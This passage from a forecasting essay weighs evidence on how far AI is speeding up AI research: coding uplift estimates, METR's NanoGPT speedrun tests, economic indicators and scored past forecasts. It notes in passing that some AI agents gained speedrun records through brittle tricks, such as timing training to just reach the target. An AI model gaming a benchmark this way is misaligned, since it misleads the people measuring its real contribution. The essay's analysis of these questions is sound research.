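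Even at 8 times the code, the coincidence removes only one source of error, because the estimated uplift still depends heavily on β, the share of time researchers spend coding. Kwa set β at one half because that was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. If the share were 30%, the uplift would be 1.9, and at 70% it would be 4.3.

Kwa also had to assume that a line of AI-written code is worth as much as one written without AI, and that researchers divide their time sensibly. But AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, ten developers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as much code per task when they could use AI, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57. When Kwa applied the central estimate to a version of his model in which AI helps less with important code, the uplift fell to between 1.8 and 2.1.

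Kwa's METR colleague Nate Rush thinks the argument puts too much weight on a single metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy as human code and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold than eightfold, and the simple formula gives an uplift of about 1.6. Kwa considers such large corrections unlikely. He also notes that any help with reading, planning or writing would raise the uplift. His central estimate for coding agents alone is about 2.5.

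### The NanoGPT speedrun

Public contests let outsiders observe some AI research directly. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contributors compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight chips. METR classified the 77 records contributors had set by March 2026, which together cut the training time from 45 minutes to under 90 seconds.

Four of those records credit an AI agent alongside a human. METR judged that none of the four involved a deep new idea, though one agent discovered that the code had been ignoring a setting for months. Recent human records were mostly similar, so four examples can't show that agents have shallower ideas than people. The records also leave out failed attempts, and nobody outside the teams knows how much people guided the agents.

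The contest resembles real research in some respects. Developers of much larger models have since used the Muon optimizer, a training method invented for the contest. But the contest uses a small model, so it is poorly suited to finding improvements that help mainly at large scale. Such improvements account for most of the past efficiency gains that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues could explain.

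### When people become the better buy

METR proposed the "expenditure horizon" to compare agents with people more carefully. Agents tend to make quick gains on a small budget and then run out of ideas, while people improve more steadily. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two make equal progress. Agents make more progress than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR estimated that a 1% improvement to the NanoGPT training code took people about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. It based this estimate on interviews with two leading NanoGPT contributors and an AI model's assessment of past records. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a March 2026 version of the code.

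GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to improve the code, but the gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speed-up of about 1.5%. Its contribution was small compared with the roughly $250,000 of labour that METR estimates people had put into the contest by April.

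The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted roughly 70% of the ideas from Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but those ideas accounted for only 50 to 60% of the speed-up. Some of the rest came from brittle tricks, such as adjusting when training stops so that the run only just reaches the target.

These dollar figures are rough. If a 1% improvement costs people $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. Most of the agents' spending went on experiments, which METR thinks its setup encouraged them to run inefficiently, but METR believes cheaper experiments wouldn't have changed the size of the speed-up much. The results cover only agents working alone, and a researcher who uses an agent might achieve far more than either could separately.

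Anthropic's internal test of the same kind of work gives a very different impression. Claude has to speed up code that trains a small model, and Mythos Preview made the code 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The results may differ mainly because Anthropic's code starts with a lot of room for improvement, as the company acknowledges, whereas dozens of people had already spent two years speeding up the NanoGPT code. Companies' most important training code is probably more like the NanoGPT code, although a new project may offer many easy gains.

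### Have discoveries become more frequent?

If AI is accelerating research, discoveries should become more frequent, whoever gets the credit. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for such an increase in public records up to August 2026.

Disclosures of security flaws accelerated most clearly. The maintainers of OpenSSL, widely used encryption software, disclosed 39 vulnerabilities by early August, compared with 6 in all of 2025. The number of flaws that attackers have exploited rose much more slowly. This could mean many of the newly found flaws matter less, but attackers can also exploit a flaw months or years after it is disclosed.

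METR found no clear acceleration in methods for making computers do the same work faster, which are closer to AI research. It examined seven series, including NanoGPT, data compression and the chess program Stockfish. Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of a faster pace. METR calls this something of a puzzle, given how many successes AI companies have announced. The companies may be keeping their best discoveries secret, or people may have spent much more on searching for security flaws than on improving these programs.

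METR thought an acceleration in mathematics was likely but hard to measure. The evidence was much stronger by December, when djbinder published *Quantifying the mathocalypse* on the forum LessWrong. The analysis ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. The previous record for a whole year was four. Counterexamples, which can be easier to find than proofs, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, slightly less than their share of human results over the past decade.

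The mathematics results show that AI can speed up a field dramatically and produce deep results. But mathematics is unusually favourable to AI, because a computer can check a proof and a mathematician rarely has to wait for an experiment. AI researchers often have to wait, sometimes for a training run that uses thousands of chips. The mathematics results are therefore good evidence of how well AI can reason, but weaker evidence of how much faster a company can develop its next model.

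### Do the figures agree?

The estimates of uplift differ, but they cover different people at different times. METR's second trial gives 1.04 to 1.22 for open-source developers, mostly using models from late 2025, and probably understates the effect. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 and the staff estimate of 4 are for Anthropic in the first half of 2026, and the staff estimate is probably too high. An uplift of 2 to 3 at Anthropic by mid-2026 fits all of this evidence reasonably well.

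The overall speed-up depends on how much AI progress relies on researchers' work, and experts disagree widely about this. Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research under which researchers would need to become 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of about 5 times, and suggests that the AI Futures Project's model implies about 8. Anthropic has estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40 times if staff were right about the fourfold gain. The essay expresses strong scepticism about that estimate.

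If speed-up is a fixed power of uplift, as in Greenblatt's formula, these estimates give:

| Uplift needed to double overall progress | Speed-up if uplift is 2.5 | Speed-up if uplift is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Nearly all of these speed-ups are below 2, so Anthropic's August judgement is compatible even with its staff's high estimate of their own output. The 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's October assessment is also within this range, but towards the upper end. METR cautions that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from that assessment could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

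Google DeepMind's steady index is harder to reconcile with a speed-up as large as 1.7, unless the company differs greatly from Anthropic. It may well differ, since Anthropic has built its products and its own work around coding agents. If both reports are given equal weight, the speed-up across the leading companies is probably smaller than at Anthropic.

AI research can progress very fast even if AI speeds it up only modestly, because companies are also adding chips. Under Greenblatt's formula, if a company has eight times the compute and its researchers are 3.5 times as productive, its AI research will run about five times as fast. AI's help with the research accounts for a factor of two, and the extra chips account for a factor of 2.5.

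## Do economic indicators move too late to warn?

If AI is already speeding up research inside a few companies, official economic statistics could take years to show the results. How much this delay matters depends on whether its cause also holds back the transformation itself, which would give people more time to prepare, or only hides a change that has already happened.

### Where the delay comes from

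Firms have to adopt a technology before it can affect their output. Census data show that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025 (Allen, 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy*).

Firms then have to reorganise. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), points out that using AI for a whole workflow requires costly integration with a firm's own systems. A 10% improvement on one task may also do little for the firm if the next step is the bottleneck.

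While firms reorganise, official statistics can make them look less productive than they are. Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce one unit a year, and it moves ten of them to redesigning its work around AI. Measured productivity falls by 10%, because the statistics include the ten people's hours but not the value of the new methods. Later all 100 return to production and make 1.2 units each. Measured productivity is then a third above its low point, although the true improvement is 20%. Economists call this dip and recovery the productivity J-curve.

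In a July interview with the Chinese business news service Yicai, the Harvard economist Jason Furman said that some firms are in the dip of the J-curve, most haven't used AI on a large scale, and perhaps 10% have worked out how to gain a lot from it. This is plausible, but a firm in the dip looks the same in the data as a firm that is wasting its money. Several years of disappointing figures can therefore fit the J-curve whether or not AI is useful.

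Statisticians revise their first estimates, sometimes by a lot. They cut their estimate of jobs added in the United States in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000 (Fortune, 2026). With about 160 million jobs in the economy, that revision alone would raise estimated productivity growth for the year by about a quarter of a percentage point. That is more than a third of the recent rise in productivity growth that Syverson describes, from 1.5% to 2.2% a year.

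Even after revision, economists interpret the same figures differently. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, estimated that productivity grew by 2.7% in 2025 and concluded that the economy was entering the J-curve's "harvest phase", though he wanted several more periods of growth to confirm it. The economist Alex Imas changed his mind after a large upward revision, and wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the national data were starting to show gains from AI. But CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* finds that the apparent technology boom disappears after adjustments for hours worked or for how intensively firms use their resources. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) attribute the pickup mostly to factors that predate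 generative AI.

### Electricity and computers

Thomas Edison's Pearl Street power station began supplying New York in 1882. Daly (2026), in *The AI Moment?*, dates the strong productivity growth from electricity to 1920–1940. At first, many factory owners replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor that drove the same shafts and belts. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

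Computers also took years to raise productivity. Much of the productivity growth of the 1990s came from technology that firms had bought in the 1970s and 1980s, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House report by the Council of Economic Advisers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that he could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Syverson notes that productivity then grew by nearly 3% a year from 1995 to 2004. The United States has not sustained productivity growth that fast since ChatGPT appeared.

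Most of the delay in these cases came from the time the technologies took to change the economy. Electricity had done little for factory output by 1900, so even perfect statistics would have shown little effect that year. People often cite these cases as evidence that economic indicators are slow, but they are better evidence that new technologies take decades to change an economy.

### The Transformation Tracker

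The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's Transformation Tracker is the most systematic attempt to detect AI's transformation of the economy. It follows 12 American indicators, which cover three of Nordhaus's tests as well as growth, interest rates, automation along supply chains and energy.

To judge whether an indicator is unusually high, the lab fits a straight-line trend to its history up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and models how long deviations from that trend typically last. It uses both to simulate many possible histories, then refits the trend to each one and generates values for the years after 2019. These values give a range that would be unsurprising without a transformation. The lab then compares the latest year's average with that range. It counts a result in the top 5% as strong evidence of transformation, one between the 80th and 95th percentiles as mild evidence, one in the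 bottom 20% as contradictory, and anything else as neutral.

In the update of July 1, 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab gave these ratings:

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Neutral (6) | Output growth; total factor productivity growth; labour productivity growth; capital's share of spending along the supply chain, for electronics and for the industry where it is highest; growth in energy consumption |
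| Mild (4) | Ten-year real interest rate; information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research capital; growth in electricity generation |
| Strong (2) | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |

In *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), the Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated seven indicators neutral, three mild and two strong for May. The only change from the previous ratings was that real interest rates moved from neutral to mild. The lab found no decisive evidence of transformation in either set of ratings.

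Six of the 12 indicators are above the neutral range, whereas chance alone would put two or three there if nothing had changed and the indicators were independent. But the comparison range makes high ratings more likely for any series that was already rising, because the lab centres the range on the level the fitted trend had reached in 2010 and doesn't extend the trend beyond that year. For example, a share that had risen by 0.3 percentage points a year since 1997, with random deviations of about 1.5 points, would be nearly five points above its 2010 level by 2026. That is more than three times the usual deviation, so the share would count as strong evidence even if its growth rate had never changed.

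The two indicators rated strong are capital's share of income and the share of software and research, and the lab says both are continuing their historical upward trends. It deliberately chose a method under which a persistent trend counts as evidence. This is reasonable for judging whether the economy is getting closer to one in which machines do most of the work, but much less useful for judging whether AI has changed anything, which would require a break in the trend. Output and productivity growth, where a transformation should be most obvious, show no break.

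The one-year average also makes the tracker slower. If growth suddenly rose from 2% to 4% a year, the average would take six months to reach 3%, and the lab would still have to wait for the data.

### How totals can be silent and then jump

An AI sector can grow very fast for years without visibly affecting the whole economy. If it makes up 0.1% of output and triples every year, it adds 0.2 percentage points to growth in the first year, 0.6 in the second, 1.8 in the third and more than five in the fourth. National growth often varies by a point or more from one year to the next, so the first two years would look normal and the third could look like an ordinary boom.

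Anyone who measured the sector separately would have seen it triple from the start. Economists from the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada have tried to measure AI this way, according to the newsletter Import AI. They put the American AI economy at about $250 billion in 2025, or roughly 0.8% of output. If it tripled in a year, it would add about 1.6 percentage points to that year's growth, provided it didn't displace other production.

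They also estimate that the sector is growing by around 2,000% a year once they adjust for improvements in AI quality. The benefit to people may be growing much more slowly, since a model that does far better on tests may be only somewhat more useful to a buyer. But if statisticians ignore quality improvements, they overstate inflation and understate growth, as RAND explains.

A sharp change in employment among one group of workers can be hard to see in total employment. The Stanford lab uses payroll records from 25,000 firms to compare jobs by how much of their work AI could do. Since November 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations and risen by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Workers of that age hold only 7.4% of the jobs in the sample. If about 38% of them are in the most exposed occupations, the same share as for workers of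 all ages, the 5.8-point gap changes total employment growth by less than 0.2 points a year.

The fall in junior hiring may be an early effect of AI, and payroll data arrive every month. But the cause is still uncertain. A Danish study found the same pattern by age but no link to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI, and another study attributed the fall to remote work.

Unremarkable growth in 2026 is compatible with very different economic effects from AI by 2030. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the American economy over that period. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15% a year.

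### Faster signals

Forecasters who want economic evidence sooner can look at AI companies' spending and revenue, how many firms use AI, and share prices. Each of these moves before productivity does, but can also move for reasons that have little to do with AI's capabilities.

**Capital spending** is the earliest of the four because companies build data centres before they can sell what runs in them. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, reports that spending on data centres and their equipment has reached about 2.5% of American GDP, or $840 billion a year. Using the Federal Reserve's main economic model, he estimates that the boom had raised GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, or by about 0.6% including the effect of the rise in share prices that came with it. The effect is small because the United States imports most of the equipment.

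Furman's more important point for forecasters is that all of this is extra demand. Building a data centre raises output while construction crews and suppliers are at work, even if nobody ever uses the building productively. He sees signs of higher productivity too, but calls them "debatable and not large".

The boost to GDP from investing in AI is easily confused with the lasting gains from using it. The Council of Economic Advisers reported that AI investment raised GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025, and suggested that this seemed to rule out the lowest forecasts of AI's impact. But the lowest, 0.9 to 1.6% over ten years, is a forecast of the lasting gains, so an investment boom can't refute it.

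The same confusion could arise in reverse. In Furman's simulation, an end to the boom and the loss of AI share gains would cut growth by about half a percentage point the following year. Financing alone could cause this. In Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026), Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that data centres could require investment of 3.6% of GDP a year through 2032, increasingly funded by debt. If lenders pulled back, growth would slow even though the models were as capable as before.

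Soto and colleagues explain that company accounts measure AI spending imperfectly, because they include investment unrelated to AI and increasingly omit data centres that the companies lease.

Revenue is better evidence of usefulness because customers have to pay. Carollo and colleagues find that AI model producers now account for a noticeable share of the American software industry's output. The AI Futures Project already uses revenue as one input to its forecasts.

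Revenue can stay flat or fall even as AI does far more work, because the price of a given amount of AI work has been falling fast. If the price falls by 90% and customers use ten times as much, revenue stays the same. If they use only five times as much, it halves. Quiggin (2026) argues in *The singularity and the knife-edge* that the fate of the investment boom depends on whether use grows enough to offset falling prices. He finds it slightly more plausible that AI will transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave most others largely unaffected. Revenue also excludes any model that a company keeps for its own research.

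Adoption figures depend heavily on who answers and what the survey asks. The Census figure was 18% of firms, but 69% of businesses reported using AI in a four-country survey of nearly 6,000 executives, according to the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Larger firms are more likely to use AI, so differences in firm size between the surveys may explain part of the gap.

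These surveys also count a firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot the same as a firm that has rebuilt its business around AI. In *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), American executives report widespread but shallow adoption, and they perceive larger gains than the researchers can measure. The developers in METR's first trial similarly overestimated their own speed.

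Adoption can also saturate. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, updated in November 2026, reports that 62% of Americans used generative AI in May, but only about a quarter of those users did so every day. Executives in seven countries expect the share of firms that use any AI to rise by only four percentage points over three years. A transformation could therefore begin with almost no change in the number of users, if existing users hand more of their work to AI. Hours of use, or the share of tasks that firms delegate completely, would be more informative than the number of users.

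**Share prices** respond within seconds. Furman finds that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared. Their value has more than tripled, while the rest of the market has risen by about half. Investors expect large profits from AI, but a few companies can become very profitable without an economic change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Prices also swing much faster than the technology changes. On July 23 the seven largest technology companies lost about $800 billion in value after Alphabet and Tesla reported spending more cash than they brought in.

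Share prices, investment and GDP growth are partly linked. When investors' optimism raises share prices, people feel richer and spend more, which raises GDP, and companies can pay for data centres more easily. A forecaster who treated the three as separate signs of transformation would partly be counting the same optimism more than once.

Comparing industries is a more specific test. If AI is raising productivity, output per hour should grow faster in finance or professional services, where AI can do more of the work, than in construction or hotels. Soto and colleagues find that productivity does grow faster in the more exposed industries, but that the trends in all groups have been fairly steady over time. A widening gap between the groups would be good evidence that AI was raising productivity, and it could appear before the national figure changed much.

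### If institutions set the pace

Slow indicators are less of a problem if the transformation will also be slow. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that it would be slow in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), comparing AI to electricity and the internet. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society.

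In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. On this view, the time it takes to complete a trial is a good guide to when people will live longer, unlike the number of new molecules that AI proposes. Forecasters should then watch adoption and reorganisation, which would give years of notice before their full effect on output.

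The history of electricity supports this argument, and so does the gap between AI's test scores and its effect on productivity in 2026. The argument is weaker as a prediction about AI that can do nearly everything people can. Such AI could help to reorganise firms, or run new ones that don't need reorganising. Kapoor and colleagues don't treat institutions as fixed, since they want researchers to study how to speed up drug testing. If reforms succeed, past delays will be a poor guide to future ones.

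### Dangers that don't wait for adoption

The argument about institutions applies to effects that need millions of people and firms to change what they do, but some dangers need only one capable model and one user. The jump in disclosed OpenSSL security flaws, for example, came while national productivity data showed no clear effect of AI. An attacker who finds such a flaw first doesn't have to retrain a workforce or wait for a regulator. The same is true of an AI company that automates its own research, and of a government that builds autonomous weapons, which Karnofsky's original definition counted as a possible route to transformation.

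For such cases, Kapoor and colleagues plan regular tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended research, rather than relying on economic data. The tests are partly meant to give early warning of AI that improves itself. In the first round, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues also expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to become more resilient to misuse instead of depending on developers to prevent it.

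Economic indicators could still give some warning of unemployment or a surge in growth, but governments need time to respond. In the tripling example, a government that waited until AI added 1.8 points to growth would have about a year before it added more than five, and less in practice, because data take time to publish and revise. *'We are driving in the fog'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that more than 200 economists, 16 of them Nobel laureates, called in July for immediate action to understand AI's economic effects. They admitted that the data were too poor to show those effects.

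## How forecasts made since 2020 have scored

Nobody can yet score a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, because it hasn't arrived. Its absence so far is also weak evidence about who is right. Suppose one forecaster gave it a 2% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and another gave it 20%. They gave 98% and 80% to it not arriving by then, so that outcome favours the first forecaster by a factor of only 1.2.

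Anyone can check the intermediate predictions, such as how fast compute would grow or how well models would do on a test by a certain date. A good score on these doesn't guarantee a good forecast of transformative AI itself, and a forecaster can get a date right for the wrong reasons.

Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, reviews Daniel Kokotajlo's August 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like" with him. Kokotajlo expected capable AI agents in 2025 and widespread AI assistants in 2026, and both came roughly on time. But he thought developers would get there by training language models to play games such as Diplomacy, and they used mathematics, coding and web research problems instead. He also expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, but it got worse. He predicted that a flood of AI propaganda would split the internet along political lines, which mostly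 didn't happen. Kokotajlo thinks he was somewhat lucky with the exact years.

Much of the biological anchors model's reasoning has held up, but most forecasters now think its median date of about 2050 is far too late.

### Cotra, Davidson and the missing algorithms

Astral Codex Ten traces most of the error to one number. It compares the growth rates that Cotra and Davidson expected with Epoch AI's data, using a 2025 re-run of Davidson's model by John Crox:

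| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Physical training compute | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |
| Years to grow by a factor of 10^10 | 18 | 9.7 |

The 2.8 is the forecast total divided by the forecast for algorithms. The number 3.6 appears twice in the table by coincidence. The last row repeats the earlier example, in which training compute starts at 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and has to reach 10^33. With Epoch's growth rate, the requirement is met around 2030 instead of 2038.

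On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the error. Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and chip prices but left out the length of training runs. Companies had been training their models for longer, which increases compute without requiring more chips.

Keeping the 16-month halving time that Cotra started from, which implies 1.7-fold progress a year, would have cut the 18-year wait only to 15 years. According to Astral Codex Ten, that figure came from matching a 2012 image classifier, a task that had become easy and left little room for improvement, while algorithms were improving much faster on the hard tasks at the frontier.

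The re-run itself gives different figures for growth in effective compute, about 2.5-fold expected and 12-fold observed. The forecasts in the two comparisons roughly agree about algorithms but differ about physical compute. In the default settings of Davidson's interactive model, world output grows by 3% a year, the share of it spent on chips by 19%, and the share of those chips used for training by 55%. Multiplying these rates gives 1.9-fold growth a year, well below the 2.8-fold in the table. The expected rate also depends on which years are counted, because Cotra expected spending to rise faster before 2025 than afterwards.

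The estimate of 12-fold actual growth a year comes from multiplying threefold algorithmic progress by fourfold growth in training compute, the lower end of Epoch's four- to fivefold range. The 10.7-fold estimate uses 3.6-fold growth in compute and the same algorithmic progress. By either estimate, the forecast was much too slow. The gap may be wider, because with Ho and colleagues' sixfold algorithmic progress, growth could be as high as 30-fold a year, which would shorten the 18-year wait to under seven years.

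Cotra forecast AI training costs more accurately than the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. She predicted $1 billion for 2025, while their median forecast was $35 million by the end of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, cost about $400 million to train. By that estimate, Cotra was too high by a factor of 2.5 and the superforecasters were too low by a factor of 11.

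### How much of the new date is measurement

According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 with Epoch's numbers, so correcting one or two parameters would have produced an excellent forecast. I think this is too generous, because the faster growth rates only move full automation of the economy from 2040, the original default, to late 2034.

The rest of the change comes from a judgment about what AI could already do. Crox guessed that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks (range 1 to 10%), and admitted that this was hard to ground in data. In Davidson's model, full automation takes about a million times more effective compute than automating 1% of tasks. Starting from 2.5% in 2024 lowers the requirement from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32, a factor of 5,000. That change alone gives a date of 2032, and both changes together give late 2028. The headline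 date of 2030 averages three scenarios that differ in how much AI could already do and how quickly progress slows. They reach full automation in 2026, 2027–28 and 2035.

The aggressive scenario, with full automation by the end of 2026, has not come true. In the central scenario, AI would be able to do at least 20% of AI research tasks by then. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August is roughly consistent with this, although leading work isn't the same as being able to automate it.

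Cotra's anchors have hardly been tested. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year from 10^23 FLOP in 2020, it is now between 10^29 and 10^30. That exceeds the lifetime anchor's median of 10^28, but she gave that anchor only 5% of the weight. At the same rate, effective compute would reach the short-horizon anchor (10^31) around the beginning of 2028 and the medium-horizon anchor (3 × 10^34) in 2031. If growth has instead been 30-fold a year, developers passed the short-horizon anchor some time ago without producing transformative AI. Uncertainty about algorithmic progress therefore makes it hard to say which anchors have failed.

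Astral Codex Ten argues that the short-horizon anchor is already ruled out, because AI can do most tasks that take people seconds. This seems to confuse METR's time horizon with Cotra's effective horizon length, which concerns training. A model that learned mostly by predicting the next word can now do tasks that take people many hours. If anything, that supports the idea that short-horizon training can produce models that do long tasks.

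The choice of anchor made less difference to Cotra's forecast than the debate about it suggests. Astral Codex Ten notes that the model's estimate barely changes when only the medium-horizon anchor is used. Cotra gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median forecast. Her assumption of fixed halving times, which Hobbhahn criticized, explains much of that.

### Benchmarks surprised the superforecasters

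Forecasts of capabilities resolve sooner, so more of them can be scored. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which produced the $35 million forecast, brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have resolved.

The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Across four questions about AI, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. Three of the questions were about benchmarks, including the MMLU knowledge test. The fourth was whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters put the probability at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%, and AI reached that level in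 July 2025.

These forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not biased against all fast technological change. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the real figure was 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters didn't beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, and simple rules do well on both. The result may therefore be only weak evidence for favouring extrapolation over judgment.

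### One year ahead: the 2025 survey

Forecasters who follow AI closely did much better over one year. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people around the start of 2025 to forecast the end of that year. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so this was an unusually bullish group. Epoch AI analysed the results:

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
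|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
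| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The starting scores for SWE-bench and FrontierMath include OpenAI's o3, which some respondents may not have taken into account.

The benchmark forecasts were good, except for those on Cybench, a hacking test. Some respondents had assumed that companies would avoid reporting high scores that would attract more scrutiny. The group also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, and OpenAI did.

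The revenue forecast was too low by almost a factor of two. The survey's starting figure was partly out of date, since the three companies' combined revenue was probably closer to $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Even from $6.4 billion, the two- or threefold growth that many respondents expected would have brought revenue to $19 billion at most, but it grew 4.8-fold.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has observed that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but become useful only at the slower rate predicted by people with long timelines. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports this, with revenue as a possible exception. I give that exception a lot of weight because revenue is the only item in the survey that depends on someone paying.

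People's accuracy in forecasting benchmarks was little guide to whose long-run view is right. Those who expected transformative AI by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly found no correlation between accuracy on short-run questions and beliefs about the risk of human extinction. Two people who predict the same FrontierMath score for next year can still differ by decades on when transformative AI will arrive if they interpret that score differently.

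### AI 2027 against the calendar

In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described month by month how AI might go from unreliable agents to superintelligence by the end of 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were later, so the scenario was somewhat faster than they expected overall.

*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) measured real progress as a fraction of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. In the scenario, the leading AI company is worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI took six months, until October, to reach that valuation, which is about a third of the predicted pace.

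A February assessment put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario's takeoff begins 21 months after publication, but at the slower pace it would begin after 32 months, at the end of 2027. With an allowance for slower growth in compute and staff, the takeoff would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The accuracy of the predictions varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. Compute was mostly on schedule, except that the largest training run had probably not grown since GPT-4.5.

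How to combine these results is subjective. The 65% comes from averaging over categories. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Both are higher because seven of the 15 predictions are about compute. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the 65% figure because they are less certain about what a given amount of compute will achieve than about how much compute there will be.

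It can be unclear what a forecast predicted. The graph of time horizons published with the scenario contained an error. METR's 80% time horizon has grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical trajectory from the underlying model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown on the graph.

In August, AI Futures raised the overall grade to between 70 and 90%. Part of the improvement may come from a change of method, because it had also dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including a conspicuous miss on SWE-bench. The largest miss by then was public attention to AI, as it was in the AI Digest survey. In the scenario, the Chinese government also merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but there was no sign of that. The scenario's estimate that Chinese developers would be about six months behind was close to the measured gap of seven months.

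These are authors marking their own work. They do publish the misses, and their predictions were specific enough for other people to check.

### Task length outran the trend

Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* describes a forecast by Ajeya Cotra that she soon revised upward. On 14 January 2026, she predicted that the best 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. The longest measured horizon at the time was about five hours, and the old trend implied a little under 20 hours by December. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra concluded that her forecast was much too conservative and raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

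METR's November results reportedly put the best models at about 40 hours, or one work-week. If that figure is right, her January median was too low by about 0.7 doublings and her February guess was too high by at least 1.3. The result is at the edge of her original range. She seems to have revised her forecast too far in response to the noisy estimate for Opus 4.6. But METR's tasks changed in between, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact comparison.

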